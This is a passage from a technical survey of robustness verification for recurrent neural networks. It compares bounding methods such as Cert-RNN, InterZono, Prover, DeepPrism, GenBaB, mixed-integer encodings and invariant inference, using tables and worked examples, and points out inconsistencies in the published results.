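| Plain | 2 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.64 | 4.01 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 2.66 |
| LSTM | 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 8.42 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 29.24 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 90.99 |

Cert-RNN's average radius was larger than POPQORN's on all 17 networks. For the plain network with two time steps, Cert-RNN certified about 75 per cent of the inputs at a radius of 0.01, while POPQORN certified 25 per cent. On LSTMs, however, Cert-RNN's advantage fell from 23 per cent at one time step to 4 per cent at seven.

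Cert-RNN's speed advantage on LSTMs holds up better. It ran about 17 to 19 times faster than POPQORN on the four LSTMs in the table, because it computes its planes by formula instead of by gradient descent. The paper's text gives 23 times for the smallest LSTM, but its reported running times give 17.6. On the plain digit networks, POPQORN was four to nine times faster, which the Cert-RNN paper attributes to POPQORN's parallel code. On a plain network that reads film reviews, Cert-RNN was again faster, taking 40 minutes compared with more than 22 hours for POPQORN.

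Cert-RNN explains its larger radii by saying that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic and so loses the dependencies between variables. This does not fit the POPQORN derivation by Ko and colleagues, who carry linear bounds back to the input frames and add up the coefficients before bounding anything. The choice of bounding lines or an implementation detail seems a more likely cause, but the experiments do not separate these possibilities.

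The coarse method does not use the doubtful upper plane, so it is a useful check on the LSTM results. It certified smaller radii than POPQORN on all nine LSTMs, for example 0.0132 against 0.0152 at one time step and 0.0031 against 0.0054 at seven. Cert-RNN's lead on LSTMs therefore comes entirely from the finer planes, and some of it may come from invalid planes.

### Letting every frame move

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, extend this approach to perturbations of all frames at once. They note that a network can withstand every change to a single frame and still fail when several frames change together. They call their method the first certified defence against such attacks, and *Cert-RNN* also states that POPQORN cannot handle them. Both claims are wrong, because Ko and colleagues let every frame change in POPQORN's derivation and main experiments.

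Perturbing all the frames instead of one loosens the bounds because every time step then adds uncertainty to the state. The lines around each tanh have to cover a wider range, so they fit less closely. In Cert-RNN's trial with all frames perturbed, the average radius fell from 0.0157 to 0.0126 for the plain network with two time steps and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 for the one with fourteen.

### InterZono

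A zonotope can include states that are plainly impossible. In the worked example, h₁ went down to −1.536, although tanh never falls below −1. A box would have stopped at −0.999. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep both shapes. Their InterZono is the intersection of a main zonotope, which records common causes, and a support zonotope, which starts again as a box after every activation. One time step works as follows:

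1. Apply the weights and biases to both shapes.
2. Compute each pre-activation's range from both shapes and keep the higher of the two lower ends and the lower of the two upper ends.
3. Use this range to choose the parallel lines, and pass the main zonotope through them.
4. Apply the activation to the two ends of the range, and make the result the new box.

The printed formula for the last step uses the endpoints of the range instead of their tanh values. This must be a mistake, because for a range of 1 to 5 the formula would give a box that contains no possible value of tanh.

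The same construction with ReLU shows the benefit on the example network. With the chord slope, a zonotope has the same lower line as back-substitution had earlier and certifies a radius of about 0.310. At ε = 0.35, the zonotope's lower bound on A's score is 0.532, which is below B's score of 0.6, while the box's lower bound is 0.65. InterZono keeps the better of the two bounds at each step, so it certifies the full radius of 0.4.

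InterZono is provably at least as tight for one activation step from the same starting set. The parallel lines and the box each enclose every value the activation can produce, so their intersection does too, and that intersection lies inside the main zonotope. The proof does not extend to a whole sequence, because the tighter range leads to different lines at the next step. As with the bounding lines in earlier sections, a closer local fit can still give a worse final bound.

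InterZono certified more inputs than a plain zonotope on all eight networks tested. The networks classify film and Yelp reviews, and the perturbations apply to the word vectors.

| Network | Film reviews: zonotope | Film reviews: InterZono | Yelp: zonotope | Yelp: InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% | 15.67% | 27.37% |
| LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% | 14.32% | 22.60% |
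| GRU, 32 units | 17.38% | 17.83% | 21.69% | 22.07% |
| GRU, 64 units | 17.14% | 18.18% | 28.81% | 29.44% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 2.18 times is the ratio of 14.81 to 6.80. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* describes InterZono as twice as precise as a zonotope, which is true of one network in the table. The GRUs gain at most about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's larger number of non-linear functions, though a GRU unit also computes three products per time step.

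The four Yelp networks have the same ordinary accuracy, to two decimal places, as the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with RNN-Guard. If they are the same networks, their training had already favoured InterZono's bounds, and the gain might differ on networks with ordinary training. The extra precision adds no noticeable running time on the film reviews and about 12 to 21 per cent on Yelp.

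### Training for a certificate

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. To train for a certificate, the program computes the set of possible scores for each training input and uses the worst loss in that set. It usually adds the ordinary loss too, so that the network does not lose too much accuracy. The network then learns weights that keep the bounds narrow.

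Even loose bounds work well for training. Cert-RNN trained plain networks with intervals and with its own tighter bounds, then certified all of them with its own method. For a detector of malicious web addresses, the average radius was 0.0361 after ordinary training, 0.0702 after training with intervals and 0.0730 after training with Cert-RNN's bounds. For toxic comments, the figures were 0.0332, 0.0428 and 0.0436. Most of the improvement came from training with any bound, and the tighter bounds gave radii only 2 to 4 per cent larger than intervals did.

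Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks with RNN-Guard and compared the results with those of five other training methods, including adversarial training, which adds the results of attacks to the training data. They report certified accuracies 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points higher than the other methods achieved. The smallest gain was for a plain recurrent network on film reviews, where RNN-Guard reached 65.29 per cent and adversarial training 49.82 per cent. The largest was for a GRU on Yelp, where none of the other methods produced any certified inputs.

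A network with a certified accuracy of zero may still withstand attacks on some inputs. On film reviews, the adversarially trained LSTM with 32 units had a certified accuracy of 0.65 per cent, yet it withstood a standard attack on 62.14 per cent of the inputs. Its bounds were loose because its training did nothing to keep them tight.

A more serious problem appears when the certified accuracies are set beside the results of a stronger, adaptive attack, which tries many combinations of methods. If the certificates are valid, the share of inputs that survive at the same radius should be at least as high as the certified share. The reported figures contradict this:

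| Network with 32 units | Training | Certified | Survived the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, film reviews | adversarial | 49.82% | 29.54% |
| Plain, film reviews | RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 61.37% |
| LSTM, film reviews | RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 56.80% |
| Plain, toxic comments | RNN-Guard | 76.41% | 36.56% |

All eight RNN-Guard networks tested with this attack show the same contradiction. Either the attack used a larger radius or other inputs than the paper states, or some of the certificates are wrong. The doubtful plane for gate products cannot be the whole cause, because plain networks have no gates. The misprinted box formula would affect plain networks if it also occurs in the code. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the reported gains in certified accuracy are hard to rely on.

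The LSTMs and GRUs also lose 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on film reviews, while the plain networks lose more than 7. The losses are 6.5 to 7.8 points on Yelp and 1.2 points or less on toxic comments. Training also takes far longer. For the LSTM with 32 units, one pass through the film reviews took 9 seconds with ordinary training, 58 minutes with RNN-Guard and 4 hours with Cert-RNN.

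### Forward sets compared with back-substitution

In a zonotope, the coefficient of a noise term in the final score is a product of weights and slopes, summed over all the paths from one unit to the score. Back-substitution computes the same sum, but works backward from the score. If both methods use the same parallel lines for every unit, they give identical bounds in the l-infinity norm.

Unlike zonotopes, back-substitution does not need the upper and lower lines to be parallel. It can keep the chord as the upper line while using the lower line of slope 0 that certified the full 0.4 in the example network. It can also choose new lines for each quantity it bounds, whereas a zonotope fixes them when it passes through the unit. Star sets loosen the requirement for parallel lines by adding linear constraints on the noise terms. Cert-RNN's larger radii on plain networks show that, in practice,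 the quality of the lines and planes matters as much as the direction of propagation.

Zonotopes are also tied to the l-infinity norm, because independent noise terms between −1 and 1 describe a box. An l-infinity certificate also covers the l1 and l2 norms at the same radius, as Cert-RNN notes, but back-substitution can handle each norm directly and certifies much larger radii in l1 and l2.

Neither paper compares its memory use with that of back-substitution, but counting the stored numbers gives a rough comparison. In a plain network with 32 units that reads 22 words, each a vector of 50 numbers, every word adds 50 noise terms for its perturbation and 32 for the activations, so each unit has 1,804 coefficients by the end.

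| Method | Numbers stored at the end | Growth in computation when a long sequence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 64 | about 2 times |
| Zonotope | about 58,000 | about 4 times |
| Back-substitution | about 2,800 for the lines, plus working space | about 4 times |

InterZono stores only slightly more numbers than the zonotope alone, since a box adds just two per unit. Training needs much more memory than certification because the program must keep the sets from every time step to compute gradients. Zhang and colleagues used word vectors of 300 numbers for plain networks but only 50 for LSTMs and GRUs because their graphics card lacked the memory for more. Cert-RNN ran out of time or memory on several of the larger networks they tried to train with it.

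## Splitting and optimising to enlarge the radius

When a proof fails, a verifier can try again with tighter bounds. It can choose the lines and planes that give the best bound on the margin, instead of those that fit each function most closely. It can also split a neuron's range into parts and prove each part separately. Both methods take more computation but can certify a larger radius for the same network.

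### Mixing several planes

Prover's basic method finds one lower and one upper plane for each gate product. For products of the form σ(v)tanh(z), it can also compute five of each. One plane fits the whole rectangle of possible values of v and z. For the other four, Prover cuts the rectangle in half along each diagonal in turn and fits a plane to each of the resulting triangles. It then combines the five lower planes, P₀ to P₄, into one:

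P = λ₀P₀ + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + λ₃P₃ + λ₄P₄

The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The upper planes have weights of their own.

If every plane lies on or below the surface, so does the mixture. Multiplying each inequality P_k ≤ h by a non-negative weight preserves it, and adding the results gives P ≤ (λ₀ + … + λ₄)h = h. Negative weights would break this argument even if the total were still 1. For example, 0 and −1 are both lower bounds on a surface that is never negative, but mixing them with weights 2 and −1 gives 1, which may not be a lower bound.

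Prover therefore doesn't adjust the weights directly. It adjusts an unrestricted number w_k for each plane and sets

λ_k = e^(w_k) / (e^(w₀) + … + e^(w₄))

which is always positive and makes the weights add up to 1. This function is called softmax. For each rival class, Prover then minimises the loss

L = −(lower bound on the predicted class's margin over the rival)

where the bound comes from back-substitution through the mixed planes. It starts from random numbers w between −1 and 1, computes the loss, and uses its gradient to change all the numbers together. As soon as the loss is negative, the margin over this rival is proved to be positive. If 100 rounds pass without success, the proof fails. Each rival can have its own weights, because each margin needs only one valid proof.

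The optimiser does not have to find the best weights, since every mixture along the way gives a valid bound.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* illustrates the method with an LSTM cell that takes one number x between −1.2 and 1.2 as input. The cell has two units, whose states are the scores of two classes. All the pre-activations equal x in the first unit and 0.5x + 1 in the second. The second class's score is always higher by at least 0.10, but the best-fitting planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on this margin.

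For the output product of the second unit, the five lower planes include only two different ones:

0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01 and 0.13o + 0.63c − 0.17

Here o is the output gate's pre-activation and c is the cell state. The first plane is close to the surface where o and c are both small, and the second is close where both are large. Gradient descent gives the planes total weights of 0.31 and 0.69. With similar mixtures for the other products, the lower bound on the margin rises to 0.01, which completes the proof.

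### What the mixtures gain

Prover's developers tested LSTMs on the first 100 correctly classified MNIST images, with every frame free to move by 0.01 in the l-infinity norm. The table gives the percentage of images certified:

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Single planes | Mixtures | Seconds per image, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 | 29.1 |
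| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 | 32.1 |

The mixtures help most in networks with several layers. The developers suggest that a deeper network gives the optimiser more weights to adjust, while the errors of fixed planes accumulate. Three of the single-layer networks had little room for improvement at this radius because single planes already certified 89 per cent or more. At a radius of 0.013, mixtures raised the certified count for the two-layer network from 39 to 89.

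Mixtures also helped on other data. On recordings of spoken digits, they certified twice as many inputs as single planes at the loudest perturbation tested, and for the large motion-sensor network they certified more inputs at every perturbation size. This network took less time per input than the speech networks because it has only six classes, so Prover has to prove that the predicted class outscores five others, compared with 34 for a classifier of 35 spoken words.

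Prover's developers compared it directly with POPQORN by computing a separate radius for each of seven frames, perturbing one frame at a time. They used only ten images because POPQORN is slow. Prover's average radius was larger for every frame, whether it used single planes or mixtures. For the first frame, which is the hardest to certify, Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixtures, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

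### Finer divisions in DeepPrism

DeepPrism uses the same kind of mixture but tries other ways of dividing the rectangle. For LSTMs with four frames and 32 units per layer, it certified the following numbers of MNIST images out of 100 at a radius of 0.020:

| Division of the rectangle | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| two triangles | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| four triangles | 23 | 20 | 9 |
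| four rectangles | 23 | 54 | 15 |
| nine rectangles | 23 | 57 | 15 |
| sixteen rectangles | 23 | 64 | 15 |

The rise from 18 to 64 is the largest at this radius. On the three-layer network, the largest gain was at radius 0.014, where sixteen rectangles certified 83 images, compared with 34 for two triangles. The single-layer network hardly benefited at any radius.

Finer divisions take longer, but the running times printed for the two-layer network are unreliable. Its times for nine rectangles match the three-layer network's times for four rectangles to two decimal places at all six radii, and its times for sixteen rectangles match those of another network in the same way. On the networks without this duplication, sixteen rectangles took roughly two and a half times as long as four.

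DeepPrism's lead over Prover becomes small when mixtures are used. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* attributes this to the division and the gradient descent, which dilute the effect of how each plane is chosen. The lead still widens at larger perturbations, according to an appendix to the paper.

### Are the planes valid outside their own part?

A mixture is valid only if each of its planes is valid on the whole rectangle. A plane fitted to one part may rise above the surface elsewhere.

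Take the product σ(v)z with v between −1 and 1 and z between 0 and 1, and divide this rectangle into sixteen equal ones. In the part with v above 0.5 and z above 0.75, the plane

0.467 + 0.163(v − 0.5) + 0.622(z − 0.75)

is a close lower bound. At the corner where v = −1 and z = 1, however, it is at 0.378, while the surface is at 0.269. Its average height over the whole rectangle is 0.230, although no valid lower plane can average more than 0.1345. Lowering it by 0.109 makes it valid everywhere and reduces its average height to 0.121. Without this shift, the plane would look far better than any valid one, and an optimiser that maximises the margin would tend to favour it.

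The Prover paper says that the constraints are enforced over the whole rectangle, but its printed linear program enforces them only at points sampled from the triangle. The worked example supports the text rather than the formula. If the program used only points from the triangle, some triangles would give a plane that combines the smaller slope in one variable with the larger slope in the other, but neither of the two planes in the example does this. Both planes also lie below the surface at all four corners when the cell state's actual range is used. The printed range, −0.79 to 0.62, must be a mistake, because the cell state reaches 0.767 at x = 1.2. Even if the code used the printed program, Prover's usual shift would make every plane valid, provided the code applies the shift over the whole rectangle.

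The DeepPrism paper does not state where the constraints on these planes apply or that the weights must be non-negative, and it refers readers to Prover for details of the shift and the gradient descent. The small gains on the single-layer network are some evidence that the planes are valid, because invalid planes would probably have inflated the counts there too. But the jump from 18 to 64 depends on planes fitted to a sixteenth of the rectangle, so it counts as a gain in certified inputs only if DeepPrism shifts those planes.

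### Splitting a neuron's range

Prover and DeepPrism divide a rectangle only to find bounding planes, and each mixture of these planes must hold over the whole rectangle. A verifier that splits a neuron's range can use different bounds on each part, but it must complete a proof for every part.

In the example network, chord-slope lines certify a radius of 0.310, although the true limit is 0.4. For ε above 0.2, all the looseness comes from the first ReLU, whose pre-activation x1 may be negative or positive. Suppose the verifier splits its range at zero:

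- If x1 is at most 0, the ReLU returns 0. Class A scores x2, which is at least 1 − ε, so its margin is at least 0.4 − ε.
- If x1 is at least 0, the ReLU returns x1. Class A scores x1 + x2, which is at least 0 + 1 − ε, so its margin is again at least 0.4 − ε.

Both bounds stay positive until ε reaches 0.4, so splitting one neuron certifies the full safe radius.

The verifier has to use the condition x1 ≥ 0 both when it chooses the line for the ReLU and when it bounds the final score. If it minimises x1 + x2 over the whole perturbation set, it allows x1 to fall to 0.2 − ε. The bound on the margin is then 0.6 − 2ε, and the certified radius is 0.3, smaller than without the split.

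| Method | Bound on the margin at ε = 0.35, x1 ≤ 0 | Bound on the margin at ε = 0.35, x1 ≥ 0 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split, chord slope | −0.068 | −0.068 | about 0.310 |
| split, condition left out of the final bound | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.300 |
| split, condition used throughout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.400 |

Back-substitution can include the condition by means of a Lagrange multiplier, a number β that is at least 0. When x1 is not negative, subtracting βx1 can only lower the score, so

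x1 + x2 ≥ (1 − β)x1 + x2

The right-hand side is still linear, so the verifier can minimise it over the whole perturbation set with the usual formula. Setting β = 1 removes x1 and gives the bound 1 − ε.

Optimising the lower line would also certify 0.4 here, since a slope of 0 is enough. But some proofs need a split. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is

0.6 + 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x)

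The margin's true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The upper line for ReLU(x) has to be the chord, and even with the best lower line for the other ReLU, the lower bound on the margin is only −0.15. After a split at x = 0, the margin is at least 0.6 on the negative side. On the positive side, ReLU(x) equals x, and a lower line with slope 0.5 for the other ReLU gives a bound of exactly 0.1.

If the verifier still can't certify some parts, it can split another neuron in each of them, a procedure called branch and bound. Splitting k neurons in every part produces up to 2^k parts, so the choice of neurons matters. Splitting every neuron makes a ReLU network linear on each part, but tanh and the sigmoid remain curved however often the verifier divides their range.

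### Branch and bound for gated networks

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to curved functions and products. Its method, GenBaB, is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. GenBaB first tries an ordinary proof with optimised bounds and splits only if that fails. It then keeps a list of unproved parts of the problem. In each round it takes parts from the list, splits a neuron in each, computes new bounds, and puts back only the parts it still cannot prove. The proof succeeds when the list is empty and fails if time runs out first.

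GenBaB splits the range of a quantity, which tightens the bounds on every function that takes it as input. In an LSTM, splitting the range of a cell state tightens the bounds on both the tanh at that time step and the product with the forget gate at the next. GenBaB includes the split conditions in the final bound through Lagrange multipliers, as above. To save time, it does not recompute the ranges of other neurons after a split.

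Splitting at zero suits a ReLU but is often a poor choice for tanh. On the range from −1 to 3, the area between the closest-fitting lines above and below tanh is about 2.58. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 1.30, mostly on the positive side, while splitting at 1 reduces it to 0.39. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises this total area, or the corresponding volume for a product. If a quantity enters several functions, GenBaB adds up their areas and volumes. It calculates the best points in advance for a grid of ranges and stores them in a table. This is done once per network, and took Shi and colleagues 761 seconds for an LSTM.

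Choosing the neuron is harder. Computing the new bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the initial proof, it stores linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the input frames. A split changes only the lines or planes that bound the functions taking that neuron as a direct input. GenBaB substitutes back from those functions to the neuron, then inserts the stored bounds to express the result directly in terms of the frames. The resulting number estimates the margin's bound after the split.

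In tests on feed-forward networks, the choice of which neuron to split mattered much more than where to split it. With a simpler rule for choosing the neuron and splits at the midpoint, branch and bound verified 34 of 100 hard cases for a tanh network with layers of 100 units. Using the shortcut to choose the neuron raised this to 48, and adding the precomputed split points raised it to 49. For a network with sine activations, the numbers were 9, 56 and 60. Shi and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for LSTMs.

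Their LSTM results, in inputs certified, are:

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The radius is 0.01 for MNIST and 1/255, or about 0.004, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The CIFAR-10 counts cover only undecided cases, because Shi and colleagues had already removed the images that simple linear bounds could certify and those that an attack could misclassify. The low counts therefore don't show that these networks are fragile.

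On the MNIST network, splitting added two images to the 82 that α,β-CROWN had certified without it. Most of the lead over Prover came from better optimisation. Like Prover, α,β-CROWN mixes planes, but it gets them from a formula. Suppose a gate's value g lies between g₁ and g₂, and the quantity z it multiplies lies between z₁ and z₂. Neither (g − g₁)(z − z₁) nor (g₂ − g)(z₂ − z) can be negative. Multiplying out gives two lower planes for the product:

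gz ≥ z₁g + g₁z − g₁z₁

gz ≥ z₂g + g₂z − g₂z₂

Both are valid on the whole rectangle without sampling or shifting, and both have the smallest possible average gap. Since neither fits more closely on average, the optimiser chooses the mixture that gives the best margin. It also adjusts the lines around the sigmoid and tanh.

Splitting helps other architectures far more. On one image transformer, it raised the count from 3 to 72. LSTMs probably gain less because their looseness is spread over many products at every time step, so each split removes only a small share of it.

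### Ranking neurons by their influence

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) choose which neurons to split using a method designed for recurrent networks. They begin with POPQORN's bounds, using chord-slope lines for ReLU, and split only when these bounds fail. They rank neurons with SHAP, which divides responsibility for a network's output among the quantities that produced it. They compute a gradient-based SHAP score for every hidden unit at every time step to measure its influence on the predicted class's score.

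They keep the five neurons with the largest absolute SHAP scores among those whose ranges cross zero. They split these from the earliest time step to the latest, because an early split can tighten the ranges at all later steps. After each split, they recompute the later ranges in both branches. They allow at most 31 splits, the number needed to split five neurons in every branch.

Splitting a neuron with a high SHAP score doesn't necessarily help. An influential neuron whose range barely crosses zero causes almost no slack, so splitting it removes little. GenBaB's estimate accounts for both influence and slack. Lin and Hong measure how long the SHAP scores take to compute, but do not compare the SHAP ranking with a random choice or with GenBaB's rule.

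Their printed algorithm also appears to leave the split condition out of the final bound. It restricts the neuron's range to choose new lines, but still bounds the scores over the full perturbation set. Each proof remains valid, since a bound over a larger set also holds for every part of it. However, the algorithm would recover nothing on the example network, where splitting this way lowers the radius to 0.3. It can still succeed on other networks because, when a ReLU has a negative coefficient, the bound uses its upper line, and the new lines in both branches lie on or below the old chord. Adding the split condition to the final bound, as GenBaB does, might help the algorithm succeed more often.

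For plain tanh networks, Lin and Hong split at zero. For LSTMs, they split at the point that minimises the total area between the bounding lines, as GenBaB does. They argue that this never loosens the approximation, because the point can be an end of the range, which is the same as not splitting. Splitting there therefore cannot increase the area, but it is not guaranteed to improve the margin.

### What a recovery measures

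Lin and Hong tested the first 50 samples of each data set, including any that the network misclassified. They asked whether the predicted class stays the same when every frame can move by ε in the l2 norm. For each sample, they raised ε from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then tried splitting at that radius. If the proof succeeded, they counted the sample as recovered.

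For tanh networks that read CIFAR-10 images as sequences, the original bounds eventually failed on all 50 samples. Splitting recovered:

| Time steps | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| 12 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| 24 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 32 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

A recovery shows that splitting certified at least one more step of the sweep, but not how many more it could have certified. One extra step enlarges the radius by about 10 per cent if the original bounds reached 0.010, but by only 2 per cent if they reached 0.050. Lin and Hong do not report the radii at which the original bounds failed, so their counts cannot be converted into an average gain.

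In these counts, splitting succeeds less often on longer sequences. The largest network in the table has 2,048 hidden neurons over its 32 steps, so five of them can account for only a small part of the looseness. The decline is similar for ReLU networks, though at 32 steps splitting recovers more samples for them than for tanh networks of the same width. This may be because a split makes a ReLU exact, while a tanh still needs approximate lines in both branches. On 40-step pen-stroke sequences, splitting recovered 22 samples for a tanh network with 16 units and none for one with 128.

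For small LSTMs on MNIST, the number of samples that splitting recovers depends partly on how many the original bounds fail on. With one time step, the original bounds failed on 44 samples for the network with 4 units and 16 for the network with 32. Splitting recovered 11 and 14 of these, or 25 and 88 per cent. With seven time steps, the original bounds failed on all 50 samples for every width, and splitting recovered between 8 and 15.

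## Exact encodings, search and Lipschitz constants

A plain ReLU network becomes linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. Branch and bound fixes these signs one neuron at a time. An exact encoding expresses the whole problem in a form that a general-purpose solver can use to find the maximum safe radius, given enough time. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a score can change, so it can be used without determining the signs.

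### Mixed-integer encoding

Suppose the pre-activation y of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and let h be the ReLU's output. A mixed-integer program adds a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ y

h ≤ uδ

h ≤ y − l(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ y, so h must equal y, and the first constraint rules out negative values. If δ is 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, and the second then requires y to be at most 0. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs of y and h that the ReLU can produce. The other operations in an unrolled plain network are already linear.

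Solvers usually begin by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1. The four constraints then describe the triangle bounded above by the chord and below by the lines with slopes 0 and 1. The solver then fixes the δs one at a time, which is again branch and bound.

This encoding can give the radius without a binary search. In the l-infinity norm, the limits on each frame are linear in ε, so the program can treat ε as a variable and minimize it subject to a rival class scoring at least as high as the predicted one. The bounds l and u must be valid for the largest ε considered. In the example network, the rival wins or ties when h2 is at most 0.6. With δ = 0 for the first ReLU, x2 must fall to 0.6. With δ = 1, x1 + x2 must fall to 0.6 while x1 stays non-negative. Both cases need ε = 0.4, which is the maximum safe radius.

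Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of unrolling their pendulum controller for this encoding. The network does not use frame k until step k, so the unrolled version has to carry the frame forward until then. "Input on start" multiplies every frame by its weights at the start and carries the results, while "input on demand" carries the raw frames. The controller has 16 hidden units but each frame contains only two numbers, so input on demand carries two numbers for each waiting frame instead of 16. The times below are the slowest of four runs, each with a different limit on the pendulum's angle.

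| Steps | Variables, on start | Variables, on demand | Seconds, on start | Seconds, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 207.8 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 | 0.7 |

The carried numbers must bypass the ReLU, which would turn a negative angle into 0. The printed definition of the unrolled network omits this exception, so the results are exact only if the code includes it.

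The drop to 0.7 seconds at eight steps probably means the property had become false. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, but to prove a property it has to exclude every combination of choices. At three steps, for example, the tool found a counterexample for the smallest angle in 0.125 seconds, while the next larger angle took 6.1 seconds.

These times may not carry over to classifiers. The controller rereads its whole history before every action, so eight steps require 36 copies of the cell, while a classifier that reads eight frames once needs eight. But only the pendulum's starting angle and speed vary, whereas a perturbation to a classifier's input sequence can change every number in every frame.

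The encoding cannot represent tanh or the sigmoid, which have no linear pieces. It also cannot represent the multiplication in gates, because no linear constraint can express the product of two variables. Long sequences are impractical even for ReLU networks. Sixteen units over eight steps give up to 128 undecided ReLUs, each of which can double the number of cases.

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, optimises the earlier encoding further for ReLU agents and extends it to runs without a fixed end. The method is sound and complete for bounded runs and sound for unbounded ones. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, covers a wider range of statements about behaviour over time. Like the original work, both papers concern agents acting in an environment rather than radii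 around a classifier's input.

### A bound that holds at every step

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling the network. The method looks for an invariant, a statement about the state that holds at the start and after every step. With an invariant, it needs only a single copy of the network.

Their introductory example uses the same cell as the example network here, h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)). Every frame lies between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The proposed invariant is that the state entering step t is at most 3(t − 1). The proof has three parts:

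1. At the first step, the incoming state is 0, which equals 3 × 0.
2. If the incoming state at step t is at most 3(t − 1), the new state is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is what the invariant requires at the next step.
3. At step 5, the incoming state is at most 12 and the frame at most 3, so the output is at most 15.

For a larger network, a feed-forward verifier carries out the second and third parts. It works on a "snapshot" of the network that takes the time and the incoming state as extra inputs, constrained by the invariant. The snapshot's size does not depend on the sequence length.

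The program finds the invariant by searching over the slope α in a bound of the form α(t − 1). If the verifier cannot prove the second part, the bound is too tight and the program raises α. If the second part holds but the third fails, the bound is too loose and the program lowers α. In a layer with several units, each new state depends on all the old ones, so changing one slope can invalidate the others. A mixed-integer program therefore chooses all the slopes of a layer together.

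Jacoby and colleagues' method is much faster than unrolling on long sequences. On a small network with 180 time steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

They also tested six larger networks trained to recognise speakers. These have about 220 neurons each, but most of the neurons are in ordinary layers, and only two to eight are recurrent. For each network and each length from 2 to 20 steps, they tested 25 inputs at an l-infinity radius of 0.01. The median time was 5.39 seconds, and the longest was 5,701 seconds. The number of inputs proved, out of 25, depends strongly on the number of recurrent units:

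| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In total, the method proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67 per cent) and left the rest undecided. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline on longer sequences to the form of the invariant, which keeps growing with t although the states usually do not. For example, if h(t) = ReLU(0.5h(t−1) + x(t)) with frames of at most 1, the state never exceeds 2, but the smallest valid slope α is 1, which allows an incoming state of 19 at step 20. The constant bound 2 is also an invariant and holds for any length, but it does not have the form α(t − 1).

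Two features of the experiment limit the 67 per cent result. Each query compares the correct speaker only with the runner-up, so it does not rule out a win by one of the other 18 speakers. Each input also repeats the same 40 numbers at every time step, unlike recorded speech. If the frames differ, a single range for all of them has to cover those differences as well as the perturbation. For the example input (0.2, 1.0), such a range would allow both frames to be 0.2. Class A would then score 0.4 against B's 0.6, and the proof would fail even at ε = 0. The method can also handle bounds that change linearly with time, which can fit any two frames exactly but not most longer sequences.

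### Star sets

A star set is a zonotope with extra constraints. It has a centre c and basis vectors v₁ to v_N, and consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + α_Nv_N, with the coefficients α in a polytope P

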